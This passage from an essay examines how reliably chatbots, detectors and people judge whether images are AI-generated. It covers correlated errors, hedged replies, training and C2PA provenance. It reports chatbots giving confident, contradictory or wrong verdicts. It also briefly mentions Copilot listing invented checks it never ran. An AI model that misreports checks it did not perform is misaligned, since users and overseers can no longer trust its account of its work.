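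Asking in another language changes more of the input, but the model and the picture stay the same. ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation* describes an AI-generated video of missile strikes from the 2026 Iran war. When asked in English, Grok said the video showed real Iranian strikes on Israel and gave a date, but when asked in Arabic, it said the video had nothing to do with Iran and linked it to Gaza.

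A user who saw both answers would have known that one of them was wrong about the place. But if she only wanted to know whether AI had made the video, she could have taken them as two separate confirmations that the footage was real. Alex Mahadevan, who directs the media literacy project MediaWise, told ASL19 that Grok's guess about what an image shows depends partly on the wording of the question, so asking in a different language can change the answer. Answers that differ for this reason do not have independent errors.

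ASL19 found similar confusion when the language stayed the same. Grok gave users conflicting accounts of a picture of graves in the Iranian town of Minab, and in some replies it placed the graves in Jakarta. An AI-generated video showed people pledging allegiance to Mojtaba Khamenei, the son of Iran's Supreme Leader, and Grok called it fabricated in some replies and real in others.

### Asking another chatbot

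In March 2026 a fire destroyed a building near Glasgow Central Station, and an account on X posted a video of it with a caption about firefighting in Tel Aviv. Grok's reply supported the caption, according to Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026). When another user asked about a genuine photograph of the same fire, Grok repeatedly labelled it AI-generated.

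In its trial, Full Fact also gave the video to other chatbots. ChatGPT said it matched footage of a fire in Tel Aviv, and named the Israeli outlet, the street and the date, 26 October 2024. Gemini 2.5 Pro said it was old footage from October 2024. Someone who had asked all three chatbots would have had two answers placing the video in Tel Aviv, two dating it to October 2024 and none placing it in Glasgow. ChatGPT's extra detail would probably have made the location seem more certain.

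Full Fact settled the matter by matching the video to a Vyro Media clip that the BBC had also used. It checked the photograph by identifying the street and comparing details with other pictures from the scene. A false caption on X could not have affected either comparison.

There were other cases like the Glasgow video. Full Fact lists 27 errors that chatbots made about pictures or videos before it published its articles. Fifteen involved chatbots from more than one company, and in 12 of those, chatbots from at least two companies gave the same wrong answer. A second chatbot would therefore have confirmed the error in nearly half of the 27 cases. It would have been quite useful in the rest, because it would either have avoided the error or made a different one. These rates may not apply to the companies' ordinary apps or to images that fact-checkers had no reason to investigate.

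When two chatbots make the same mistake about an image, likely causes include a shared caption and shared web pages. Similar training may be another, and could explain why Le Chat repeated Grok's mistake about a photograph from Gaza. Research on text questions suggests that shared mistakes are common. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), pairs of models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one collection of questions and 60% on another, at least about double the baseline rates. Errors overlapped more between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. Better chatbots may therefore make fewer errors but be less useful for catching one another's.

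This problem is worse for verdicts on whether an image is real, because if the only answers are "real" and "AI-generated", two tools that are wrong about the same image always agree. On a multiple-choice question with several wrong answers, two models that both fail may still choose different ones, and the disagreement can alert the user.

Asking more models doesn't necessarily help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) took a majority vote among 15 models, which was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the vote sometimes missed the correct answer because the models that failed mostly gave the same wrong one. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) found that 17 models from eight families overlapped so much in their errors on questions about pictures that they were equivalent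 to only about 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters.

A chatbot's high confidence doesn't rule out a shared error either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), a small exploratory study of difficult science questions, found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic gave some of the same wrong answers with high confidence.

### Combining different kinds of tool

A detector is a more independent check on a chatbot's verdict than a second chatbot is, because a false caption can't mislead a detector. The detector and the chatbot still make some of the same errors, because some fakes are hard for every kind of tool to identify.

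In the test by Yu and colleagues, the tools often missed the same fakes. Of the 600 fakes, 222 were accepted as real by at least 18 of the 24 tools. If the tools had missed fakes independently, each at its own rate, the number would have been only about 70. For 96 fakes, at least three quarters of the tools in each of the three groups (detectors, specialised forensic models and general models) gave the verdict "real", compared with about eight expected under independence. These 96 included an invented tower near Taipei 101 and a collage that placed a football official at two matches.

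Some pairs of tools were much closer to independent. B-Free, a detector, caught 79 of the 240 fakes that Gemini 3.8 Flash missed, or 33%, compared with 36% of fakes overall. B-Free was therefore only slightly more likely to miss a fake if Gemini had missed it, and the correlation between their misses was about 0.06. Someone who thinks a picture is 50% likely to be fake should lower that estimate to about 22% if both tools call it authentic, compared with 29% after Gemini's verdict alone.

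The gain is modest, even though the two checks are nearly independent, because B-Free misses most fakes. A user who rejects a picture whenever either tool flags it will catch 73% of the fakes instead of 60%, but may wrongly reject up to 4.7% of real photographs instead of 1.6%. Yu and colleagues tried this rule on 80 pairs of a detector and a general model. It did better than the general model alone in only 35 pairs, measured by the average of the accuracy on fakes and the accuracy on real photographs.

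A service that combines several detectors can also look more independent than it is. In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026) describe their own system, which merged five scores into one verdict. Three of the scores came from versions of a single detector, which all prepared the image in the same way and therefore failed together. On one type of computer, a software fault stopped all three from producing scores for any image, and the system presented verdicts based on two scores as if they were based on five.

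In another case, four of the five scores were missing and the remaining one indicated a real image, but the system put the probability of AI generation at 99.85%. Singh and colleagues recommend withholding the verdict unless at least two detectors of different design have produced a score. Users of such a service would need to know how many different designs contributed to the result, because the number of scores can be misleading.

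### The White House photograph

On 22 January 2026 the White House posted a picture on X of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a Minnesota civil rights activist, weeping as an officer led her away. Federal agents had arrested her over a protest in a church. About half an hour earlier, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem had posted a picture of the same scene in which Levy Armstrong looked composed.

For The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI*, reporters uploaded the White House picture, a cropped and re-encoded copy of it, and Noem's picture to Gemini and asked whether it could detect Google's watermark. Gemini replied that Google AI had probably generated or modified all or part of the first two, and that Noem's appeared to be the original.

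Google then told the reporters that it could not reproduce the finding, so they asked Gemini again, as The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* describes. Gemini's second response didn't mention the watermark, labelled the White House picture "an authentic photograph", and described Levy Armstrong as looking stoic, which fitted only Noem's version. Its third response, less than an hour later, was that the picture was not made with Google AI, though other AI tools might have been involved. Google never explained the discrepancy.

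The description of a stoic face suggests that Gemini had confused two pictures, much as it did in Schenk's tests months later, but nobody has shown that the same fault caused both errors. It also isn't clear whether the first answer wrongly reported a watermark or the third missed one.

Repeating the question could not resolve this. Two of the three answers suggested that Google AI was not involved, so a majority vote would have made a reader more inclined to believe the picture was unaltered. The cropped copy didn't provide separate confirmation either, because Gemini examined it in the same request as the original file and any fault in the watermark check could have affected both.

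Noem's post showed that someone had changed the picture, because two versions of the same moment, identical except for the face, cannot both be unaltered. Anyone could see the difference by putting them side by side, even if the watermark had been damaged, Gemini had mixed up its files, or the editor had used software from another company. The comparison was independent of the tool because nothing that could make the watermark check fail could also hide the difference between the two faces.

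The comparison did not prove which version was the original, and neither did the order of posting, since someone can publish an edited picture first. Other evidence also suggested that the White House's version was the altered one. Levy Armstrong's lawyer said he had been there and she was not crying. He had an interest in saying so, but Noem had no obvious reason to make a political opponent look calmer than she was. The White House replied through a spokesman that "the memes will continue" and didn't dispute that it had posted an altered picture.

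The comparison also couldn't show which program had altered the picture. The claim that it was Google AI rested entirely on Gemini, and The Intercept changed its article and headline after the later tests. It didn't have to correct the claim that the picture was altered, because that had support from outside Gemini.

This check was possible because someone had published the unaltered version. Image search tools traced the first appearance of that version to Noem's posts and of the altered one to the White House post. When no original is online, a witness may be the only comparable source.

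### Two people and an AI

A person can be an independent check on an AI, but less so once she has seen its answer. Berger and colleagues studied a procedure in which a person and an AI each judge a case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands; otherwise, a second person, also working without AI help, breaks the tie.

They compared these separate judgments with the usual arrangement, in which the AI gives advice and one person decides. Their data came from ten earlier experiments, including Groh and colleagues' experiment with deepfake videos, and covered more than 41,000 human judgments on subjects from skin cancer to hotel reviews. In the pooled data, the separate judgments were right 4.45 percentage points more often than people with AI advice. The gain was 4.6 points on the deepfake videos and 3 points on the headlines from DeVerna and colleagues' experiment,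 though the headline estimate was uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero.

Berger and colleagues calculated the procedure's results by combining the AI's answers with those of every possible pair of people who had worked without the AI. Nobody in those experiments went through the procedure itself, and people might take less care if they know that someone else will break a tie. The second person also means extra work, since the deepfake videos would have needed a tiebreaker 42% of the time.

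The gain came from correct AI answers that people would otherwise have ignored. When the AI was right and the first person was wrong, the tiebreaker sided with the AI 71% of the time, while people who received the AI's advice switched to its answer about half as often. But when the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the tiebreaker rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who received its advice.

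The 47% is a sign of correlated errors. Cases that mislead an AI also tend to mislead people, so a person who hasn't seen the AI's answer can still make the same mistake. The procedure had an advantage because the AI was right in 77% of all cases. With the average gains and losses that Berger and colleagues report, that advantage would disappear if the AI were right only about 53% of the time. Chatbots could plausibly do that badly on a batch of convincing fakes.

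Beating people who receive advice is also easier than beating the AI alone. If *p* is the chance that a person is right and *a* the chance that the AI is right, and all errors are independent, the procedure's accuracy is

*p × a + p × (1 − a) × p + (1 − p) × a × p*

If a person and an AI disagree about whether an image is authentic, a second person can break the tie. The final verdict is then right if the first person and the AI are both right, if the AI is wrong and both people are right, or if the first person is wrong and the AI and the second person are right. When the AI is right 80% of the time, each person is right with probability *p*, and all three judge independently, the final verdict is right with probability 1.6*p* − 0.6*p*². This is higher than the AI's own 80% only if *p* is above two thirds.

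The threshold makes sense because the procedure overrules the AI only when both people contradict it. Someone who is right two thirds of the time has 2 to 1 odds of being right. When two such people independently agree, their odds are 4 to 1, the same as the AI's at 80% accuracy. If the AI is right 90% of the time, its odds are 9 to 1, so each person needs 3 to 1 odds, or 75% accuracy, for the pair to match it.

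The rates at which people judged images or videos correctly in three earlier studies fall on both sides of the threshold:

| People judging alone | Right alone | With an AI that is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Pavão's difficult images | 54% | 69% |
| Groh and colleagues' videos | 66% | 79% |
| Kim and Kim's portraits | 85% | 93% |

On difficult images, a user would do better to follow an AI that is right 80% of the time than to let two friends outvote it. The real threshold is probably higher than two thirds, because the formula assumes independence. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) calculated that if people's judgments are highly correlated with one another's and with the AI's, the procedure can't beat both the AI alone and a majority of three people. They also cite evidence that people's decisions correlate more with other people's than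 with machines'. An AI of similar accuracy may therefore give a better second opinion than another person looking at the same picture.

### Groups that share their reasons

Members of the Reddit forum r/RealOrAI judge together whether pictures and videos are AI-generated. They can read one another's comments, so their judgments are not independent, but they can also correct one another. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, studied 285 posts in which the person posting knew the answer. The forum's software hid the answer for 12 hours, then published it with a score for what the commenters believed.

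The group was right about 72.3% of the posts. It missed 24 of the 119 AI-generated posts but called 55 of the 166 real ones AI-generated. Its "AI" verdict therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 2.4, which would raise a 50% probability that a post is AI-generated to only 71%. The odds of the group calling a real post AI-generated also rose by about 16% a month over the year.

More opinions didn't steadily improve accuracy. Elmas separately counted the comments that gave a reason for their verdict. With one such comment, or two that agreed, the verdict was right 65% of the time, but a majority of three was right only 45% of the time. Individual comments were right 66% of the time, so a majority of three independent ones should have been right about 73% of the time. The commenters shared a tendency to suspect AI, and nine of the 11 wrong majorities rejected a real item.

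When a post had four or more reasoned comments, the majority was right 85% of the time. That figure is based on 27 posts, and the figure for three comments is based on only 20, so both are very uncertain. Posts that attract many explanations may also be easier to judge, and later commenters may have followed earlier ones.

A stronger explanation for the group's usefulness is that one member can find evidence for everyone. Only 3.9% of comments traced an item to its source, for example with a reverse image search, but 20.6% of the forum's summaries of its discussions mentioned such evidence. The two figures come from mostly different posts, and the forum's ban on giving away answers probably discouraged some members from looking for sources. Still, the difference suggests that discussion gives a traced source more weight than simply counting members' opinions would.

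Votes need to be independent because each one is only a sign that the voter may be right. A link to the original is just as good if the other commenters copied one another, because anyone can open it and compare the pictures. This is also a good reason to teach people to leave the page and search. Elmas warns that a convincing but false claim about a source could sway a whole thread in the same way, so somebody still has to open the link.

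## Changing how the tool answers and how people use it

Most people who ask a chatbot whether a picture is authentic will see only its reply. Developers can change that reply, and platforms and teachers can try to change how people use it. Either change is worthwhile if it reduces over-reliance on wrong verdicts more than it increases under-reliance on correct ones.

"By as much" needs a weight, because a good tool gives many more correct verdicts than wrong ones. If *a* is the share of verdicts that are correct, then

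*gain in accuracy = (1 − a) × fall in over-reliance − a × rise in under-reliance*

For a tool that is right 80% of the time, lowering over-reliance by 20 percentage points adds four right answers per 100 images, but a five-point rise in under-reliance cancels that gain. A safeguard that makes people slightly more suspicious of every verdict can therefore harm users of a good tool even if it helps users of a bad one.

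### Admitting doubt

In September 2023, 404 Americans answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions, using any resources they liked. Some worked without AI. The rest saw replies from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time. For one group, half of the replies opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for another, half opened with an impersonal hedge such as "It's unclear, but it seems".

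People who saw no hedges got 63.9% of the questions right, compared with 72.8% for those who saw first-person hedges. Those who saw impersonal hedges got 67.9% right, which was not significantly better than with no hedges. People agreed with the AI 80.9% of the time without hedges and 74.8% of the time with first-person hedges. Since half of the AI's replies were wrong, these figures imply that first-person hedges lowered over-reliance from roughly 67% to 52% without raising under-reliance. This calculation is approximate because the figures are estimates from a statistical model.

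The hedges appeared on both correct and wrong replies, so people couldn't use them to tell which replies to doubt. People in the first-person group were about equally accurate on hedged replies (75.7%) and unhedged ones (73.6%). Seeing an occasional "I'm not sure" may have made them more careful with every reply, not only the hedged ones.

A strong hedge can also make people reject nearly every answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% when it began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% when it began "I am certain it's". If people reacted to verdicts on photographs in the same way, they would disregard almost all the correct verdicts of a chatbot that always used the first phrase. In the medical experiment, people still agreed with about 73% of the replies with a first-person hedge, perhaps because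 those replies also gave reasons and links.

Showing a probability instead of a phrase is no safer if the number is wrong. Groh and colleagues' model gave a Kim Jong-un deepfake a 2% chance of being fake, which led many people away from the right answer. *U-Lens* (2026) points out that people who notice an answer is uncertain still have to work out which part is in doubt and what to do about it. For example, "I'm not sure" under a photograph could refer to its origin, its caption or both.

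### Reasons and links

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested explanations and sources separately. In August 2024, 308 Americans answered eight factual questions of a kind most people get wrong on their own, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, they saw a fictional AI called Theta give an answer, which was sometimes wrong. The answer came with a one-paragraph explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

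The last two columns of the table apply the measured rates to an AI that is right half of the time and to one that is right 90% of the time:

| Theta's reply | Wrong answers followed | Correct answers rejected | People right, if the AI is right 50% of the time | People right, if the AI is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 78.2% | 32.8% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| With explanation | 82.8% | 21.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
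| With sources | 68.2% | 26.6% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| With both | 76.9% | 20.1% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Sources lowered over-reliance by ten points. Under-reliance also fell, though that change was not statistically significant by itself. Explanations made people follow more of the AI's answers, both right and wrong, which is useful when the AI is usually right but does little good when it is often wrong. On these figures, an explanation alone works better than sources alone once the AI is right more than about 75% of the time. People with long experience of such an AI might react differently, so the last column is only a rough guide.

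People were right more often when the explanation for a wrong answer contradicted itself, as three of the 12 did. In the one about Brazil, the answer was yes, but the population given for the country was about 213 million out of 430 million.

Explanations seem to help when they are easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations lowered over-reliance only if checking the answer took less effort than solving the task alone. If a chatbot says "The balcony matches the one in this agency photograph" and shows the photograph, users can check the claim in a few seconds. Most people lack the skill to check a claim like "The lighting is consistent", so for them it can only make the verdict more persuasive.

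Links also increase trust among people who never open them. Theta's sources made people more confident in their final answers even when Theta was wrong (5.43 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.92 without sources or an explanation). According to *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, people tend to trust answers with references even if the references are fabricated or irrelevant, but their trust falls once they check the references and find them inaccurate. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) also cites evidence that citations can raise trust even when they give weak support.

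Theta's sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so the experiment shows what good links can do. Grok's mention of Reuters under the Gaza photograph was not such a link. When the question is about an image, the linked page should show the image so that the user can compare the two versions.

### Declining to give a verdict

A tool can also withhold a verdict when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose a tool would be right on 90 of 100 images, but it declines to judge the 20 most doubtful ones, of which it would have got 13 right. It is then right on 77 of the other 80, or 96%. Declining removes seven of its ten errors but also 13 correct verdicts. Users who would have followed every verdict will judge more images correctly only if they can get more than 13 of those 20 right in some other way.

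The medical experiment gives some idea of what people do without an AI answer. Of those who worked without AI, 92.9% searched the internet, compared with 19.1% of those who saw unhedged replies. The group without AI got 74.2% of the questions right, about ten points more than the group that saw unhedged replies from an AI that was wrong half the time. If people kept following correct and wrong replies at the same rates, unhedged replies would become better than none once the AI was right about two thirds of the time.

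People can usually look up a medical fact online, but a search may find nothing about a picture from the past hour. If the tool gives no verdict on such a picture, the user may have to remain unsure whether it is authentic.

People may also treat a refusal as a verdict, as some seem to have done in the experiments by DeVerna and colleagues and by He and colleagues, so a refusal should come with a note that it is not evidence either way. Refusing works only if the tool can identify the cases where it is unreliable. A rule against giving middling scores would not have blocked the 2% score for the Kim Jong-un video, because that score was wrong but far from the middle of the range.

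### Making people judge first

Cognitive forcing means interrupting people so that they think before they accept an answer. One common design makes people commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the method to fields such as medicine and aviation, where staff use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues found that it reduced over-reliance on AI advice more than ordinary explanations did.

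Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence with AI recommendations. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from the recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. In the closest result on fake media, from *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations*, people who judged first were no more accurate. Committing first can also make people rely too little on the AI, as may have happened with Groh and colleagues' participants.

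For images, the effect probably depends on what people are asked to commit to. People judging difficult pictures by eye do little better than chance. Instead of a guess, a chatbot could ask for who posted the picture and whether the user recognises the place. This would interrupt the user just as much, but the answers might contain evidence the chatbot lacks. None of the trials above tested such questions.

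### Rewriting "this is real"

Suppose that Grok has no good evidence about the photograph of the burning apartment block. Instead of "this is real", it could reply:

> I'm not sure this shows last night's strike. I saw no signs that AI made the picture, but I miss many fakes, so that is weak evidence. The earliest copy I found is this post from 9.40 this morning (link), which doesn't name a photographer. I couldn't identify the street or find another picture of the same fire, and I haven't looked into who fired the missile. Before you share it, you could ask the poster who took it or run a reverse image search.

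The medical experiment supports the first-person hedge, and the experiment with Theta supports the link. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* gives some support for putting the weakness next to the finding, because explanations with points on both sides produced the least false trust. None of these experiments used images.

No trial supports the other parts of the reply, but there are reasons to include them. The reply separates the origin, the caption and the claim because people often take an answer to one as an answer to all three. It lists what the chatbot couldn't check so that the user knows where to look, and it suggests a next step because a hedge alone leaves her to find one. Nobody has tested the whole reply. Some people will read only the first sentence, so it has to contain the conclusion.

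Developers could avoid invented checks like Copilot's by having the software build the reply's list of checks from a record of the searches that actually ran.

The tool should drop this hedge when it has a stronger finding. If Gemini finds Google's watermark, it should say that Google's AI made or edited the picture. Adding "I'm not sure" would give people a reason to reject one of the most reliable verdicts available.

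### Labels and warnings

Platforms can label AI-generated images before anyone asks about them. *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, discussed earlier, shows how people use such labels. Each participant saw 24 simulated social media posts, six for each combination of a true or false claim with an AI-generated or human-made image. One group saw no labels, another saw a correct label on every AI-generated image, and the last group saw labels that were wrong on a third of the posts.

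The labels did little to help people reject false claims with AI-generated images, which was their purpose. People correctly rejected these claims 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it didn't. Overall, people were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones when labels were used. Their average score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, on a standard index where zero means no ability to tell the difference.

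Part of the loss came from increased belief in false claims shown with ordinary, unlabelled photographs. The researchers suggest that people may have assumed the platform labels every false post, so any post without a label had passed a check. This is known as the implied truth effect. The labels may also have drawn attention to AI and away from older kinds of deception. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but either effect would help someone who posts a miscaptioned photograph, because accurate AI labelling would leave it unlabelled.

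People relied on the labels even though they suspected some were wrong. In the group where every label was correct, 67.3% thought they had seen AI-generated images without a label, and 48.9% thought some human-made images had been wrongly labelled. Still, 75.7% of those who saw labels wanted them on real platforms. A label that read "AI-generated image, claim not checked" might cause less confusion, but the experiment used only "AI-Generated".

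General warnings are less precise than labels. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* cites two experiments in which warnings made people more sceptical of both real and deepfake videos. This scepticism leads people to accept fewer fakes but reject more real videos.

### Training people to spot fakes

People who judge a picture without an AI tool have no verdict to follow, so the equivalent test of their training is whether they catch more fakes without rejecting too many real photographs.

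Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, compared five short lessons. They recruited 1,200 Americans for the main trial and 600 for a second trial, whose analysis they registered in advance. After the lesson, each person judged ten AI-generated images and five real ones.

| Lesson | Main trial: fakes caught | Main trial: real images accepted | Second trial: fakes caught | Second trial: real images accepted |
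|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 84.0% | 68.5% | 83.3% |
| Written tips on common errors | 68.8% | 83.0% | 79.8% | 77.7% |
| The same tips with example pictures | 74.3% | 80.0% | 81.1% | 83.1% |
| A game of finding the errors | 65.7% | 81.4% | 77.7% | 74.8% |
| Ten practice images with feedback | 60.0% | 84.3% | 69.2% | 85.0% |
| How image generators work | 64.5% | 84.0% | 71.8% | 80.2% |

Tips with example pictures did best. In the main trial, they raised the share of fakes caught by 13 points, but acceptance of real images fell by four. Geissler and colleagues conclude that the lessons work "while maintaining trust in real images", but their evidence that trust was maintained is weak. They tested whether acceptance of real images changed by less than five points, and the result for the tips with pictures was inconclusive. The true effect could plausibly have ranged from a gain of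 about one point to a loss of about nine. In the second trial, the tips caused almost no loss, but the game significantly lowered acceptance of real images.

If the four-point loss in the main trial is real, people would make more mistakes after the lesson than before it when fewer than about 23% of the images they see are fake. In the test, two thirds of the images were fake.

The lesson also made people's "real" judgements more reliable, but not their "fake" judgements. In the main trial, someone who began with a 50% suspicion that an image was fake should have raised it to about 79% after a person called it fake, whether or not that person had been trained. A "real" judgement should have lowered the suspicion to 32% if it came from an untrained person and to 24% if it came from a trained one, because trained people missed fewer fakes.

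In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) found clearer evidence that training can make people worse at recognising real photographs. They gave 524 people either a general course on AI-generated faces or a shorter one on the generator whose faces they would judge. After the general course, people became significantly worse at recognising real photographs in the tests for three of the five generators. The specific courses caused no significant decline. For single faces made with GPT-5, the general course left accuracy almost unchanged (75.1% before and 75.7% after), while the specific one raised it from 82.0% to 93.9%.

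The specific course is hard to use in practice because someone looking at an unknown picture doesn't know which generator to study, or even whether a generator made the picture. Their situation is closer to that of the people who took the general course.

It is also unclear how long the benefits of training last. In the main trial by Geissler and colleagues, the gains were no longer significant after two weeks, though the tips with pictures still helped in the second trial. Guo and colleagues found no significant decline after five months, perhaps because their courses combined videos with practice questions. But their study had no untrained comparison group, and only 342 of the 524 participants came back.

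Feedback alone may help less than one would hope. In *Fooling the Mind Twice*, 110 people judged 40 videos, learned after each one whether it was real, and then judged the same 40 again. Their accuracy rose from 63.3% to 68.0%, and from 59.5% to 68.2% on a second set of videos. They wrongly rejected no more real videos than before. But they still got almost a third of the answers wrong after being told all of them, and their confidence exceeded their accuracy by 12 to 13 points.

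### Leaving the page

Lateral reading means leaving a page to find out what other sources say about it. For an image, this includes looking for earlier copies, checking who posted it and comparing other pictures of the event. It can expose a miscaptioned photograph, which inspecting hands and shadows cannot do, and it remains useful when new image generators stop making familiar mistakes.

Most of the experimental evidence comes from studies of text. Geissler and colleagues cite research on teaching lateral reading to help people judge written misinformation. They accept that reverse image search can be effective, but consider both methods too slow and demanding for everyday use. Their own trial could not test this because it measured how people judged images by eye. The researchers asked participants afterwards whether they had searched for any of the images, as a check on honesty.

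The best reason to teach people to search for an image's source is therefore the method's record in individual cases. Reverse image search identified the source of Hana's photograph from Gaza and of the Elizaldy Co picture, both of which AI tools had got wrong. Most of the people searching were professional fact-checkers, so these cases don't show how often ordinary users would succeed. A trial with miscaptioned photographs, fakes and correctly captioned photographs would show whether teaching people to search helps them more than teaching them to examine the image itself.

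### Whether people will do the extra work

Most of these safeguards require effort, and there is good evidence that many people won't make it. People opened a source for only 22% to 28% of the Theta replies that included sources. Geissler and colleagues cite an experiment in which only 2% of participants used a systematic strategy, such as zooming in, without being prompted, although such strategies helped them find manipulations. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* also reports that people often found the forcing designs that most reduced over-reliance frustrating, complex or cumbersome, which gives companies that compete for users a reason to leave them out.

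Some participants also dropped out of the trials. In the main trial by Geissler and colleagues, 70% to 77% of each group returned after two weeks, and in the trial by Guo and colleagues, 65% returned after five months. Both trials recruited through a paid research platform, so take-up of a voluntary course would presumably be lower. These figures don't measure how many users would abandon a chatbot that questioned them before answering.

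But people's willingness to check depends partly on the reply. In the medical experiment, nearly everyone searched the internet when they got no AI answer, and few did when they got an unhedged one. People in the group that saw first-person hedges reported searching after 34.1% of the hedged replies and 23.0% of the others. Shaw and Nave's participants also rejected more wrong answers when they received payment and feedback.

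A safeguard can also work when only a minority uses it. Theta's sources lowered over-reliance by ten points even though people didn't open most of them. One reader who opens the link in a public reply on X can post what she finds under it for everyone else.

In the experiment with Theta, adding source links to answers without an explanation lengthened the task by about 11 seconds when the answer was correct and 30 seconds when it was wrong. For an AI that is right 90% of the time, the links would add roughly 3.7 hours over 1,000 replies and people would follow ten fewer wrong answers, which is about 22 minutes per avoided error. This ignores any correct answers that people would otherwise have rejected. A picture editor would gladly spend that time, but someone scrolling through posts she will never share has little reason to. A chatbot could therefore save its more demanding checks for users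 who say they are about to publish a picture or accuse someone of faking it.

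## Provenance records and the rules of newsrooms, platforms, courts and law

Someone who asks a chatbot about a picture decides when to stop checking. A newspaper, platform or court can set rules for what must happen before anyone acts on a verdict. Camera and software makers can also attach a provenance record to the file, which gives people something better to check than the picture's appearance.

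### How a record moves trust from pixels to a key

When a camera that follows the C2PA standard takes a signed photograph, it goes through these steps:

1. It computes a hash, a short string of characters that depends on the whole picture, so that changing one pixel gives a different string.
2. It writes a record containing the hash and facts such as the camera model and the time.
3. It signs the record with a private key, a secret number stored in the camera. Anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature but can't produce one.
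4. It attaches a certificate, in which an issuer states whom the public key belongs to.

Software that checks the file recomputes the hash, tests the signature with the public key, and checks that the certificate's issuer is on a trusted list. None of this involves judging whether the hands or shadows look natural. Instead, the user trusts that the private key has stayed secret, that the camera signs only its own photographs, and that the issuer gave the certificate to the right party. According to Nikon's camera manual, for example, an outside vendor issues the certificate, and the photographer loads it into the camera from Nikon's cloud service.

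When someone crops a signed photograph in a program that follows the standard, the program checks the camera's record, lists the crop in a new record that includes the old one, and signs the result with its own key. A reader can see both signatures, but she has only the cropped file, so she can't recompute the hash of the original. She has to trust the program to have checked the original and listed every change. *Signals of Provenance* (Ide, Park and colleagues, 2025) mentions VerITAS, a research system that addresses this gap with a mathematical proof that an image has undergone only permitted edits.

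Certificates expire, and an issuer can revoke one early, for instance after a theft of the key. The picture and its signature stay the same when this happens, so the checking software has to look up the certificate's status. A trusted timestamp, in which a timestamping service signs the record together with the current time, can show that the signature already existed before the certificate expired or the theft took place. Canon (2026) announced a system for news organisations that issues certificates, applies such timestamps and verifies the history of pictures from two of its camera models. A newsroom that adopts the whole system depends on one company at several links:

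| Link | What the reader relies on | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | It signs only photographs that it took | A flaw makes it sign other images |
| Key | Nobody else has it | Someone copies it |
| Issuer | It gave the certificate to the right party | An impostor obtains one |
| Editing program | It lists every change | It leaves one out |
| Checking software | It looks up revoked certificates | It accepts one that the issuer has withdrawn |

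### Nikon's withdrawn certificates

The first of these links failed at Nikon in 2025. On 27 August the company released software that added C2PA records to its Z6III camera. The photographer Adam Horshack showed that the camera could sign images fraudulently. Nikon confirmed the fault eight days after the release and then suspended the service, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that Nikon decided to revoke every certificate issued up to then.

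A fraudulent image of this kind would have passed the check because a real Nikon camera had signed it with a valid key. The cryptography worked as intended, and a reader could not have detected the fraud from the file.

Revoking all the certificates also removed the backing for genuine photographs, since a signature from a faulty camera can't show whether a picture is genuine. Timestamps would not have helped, because the fault was there from the first day. Revocation protects readers only if their checking software looks for it, which a camera maker can't ensure alone.

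Still, this failure had a known start and cause, and it was publicly announced. Newsrooms get no such notice when a detector begins to miss a new generator's images. A newsroom that had kept Nikon's signed files could recheck them, but one that had relied on a detector might never learn which of its old verdicts to doubt.

### What a valid record leaves open

If every link holds, a valid camera record shows that a particular camera took the picture and that nobody has changed it since, except as listed. It doesn't show that the scene was genuine. A camera with Content Credentials would have signed the photographs of cardboard fairies that fooled Conan Doyle. It would also sign a photograph of a screen showing an AI-generated picture.

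The record doesn't verify the caption either. A recorded time can expose some false captions, because a picture with a trusted timestamp from 2022 can't show last night's fire. But the camera takes the shooting time from its own clock, which the owner can usually set, and a timestamp added today to an old picture shows only that the picture existed by today.

A missing record is usually very weak evidence that a picture is fake. Suppose 2% of authentic pictures and no fakes reach the user with a valid camera record. A fake is then only 1.02 times as likely as an authentic picture to lack one, so a missing record raises a 50% suspicion that a picture is fake to only 50.5%.

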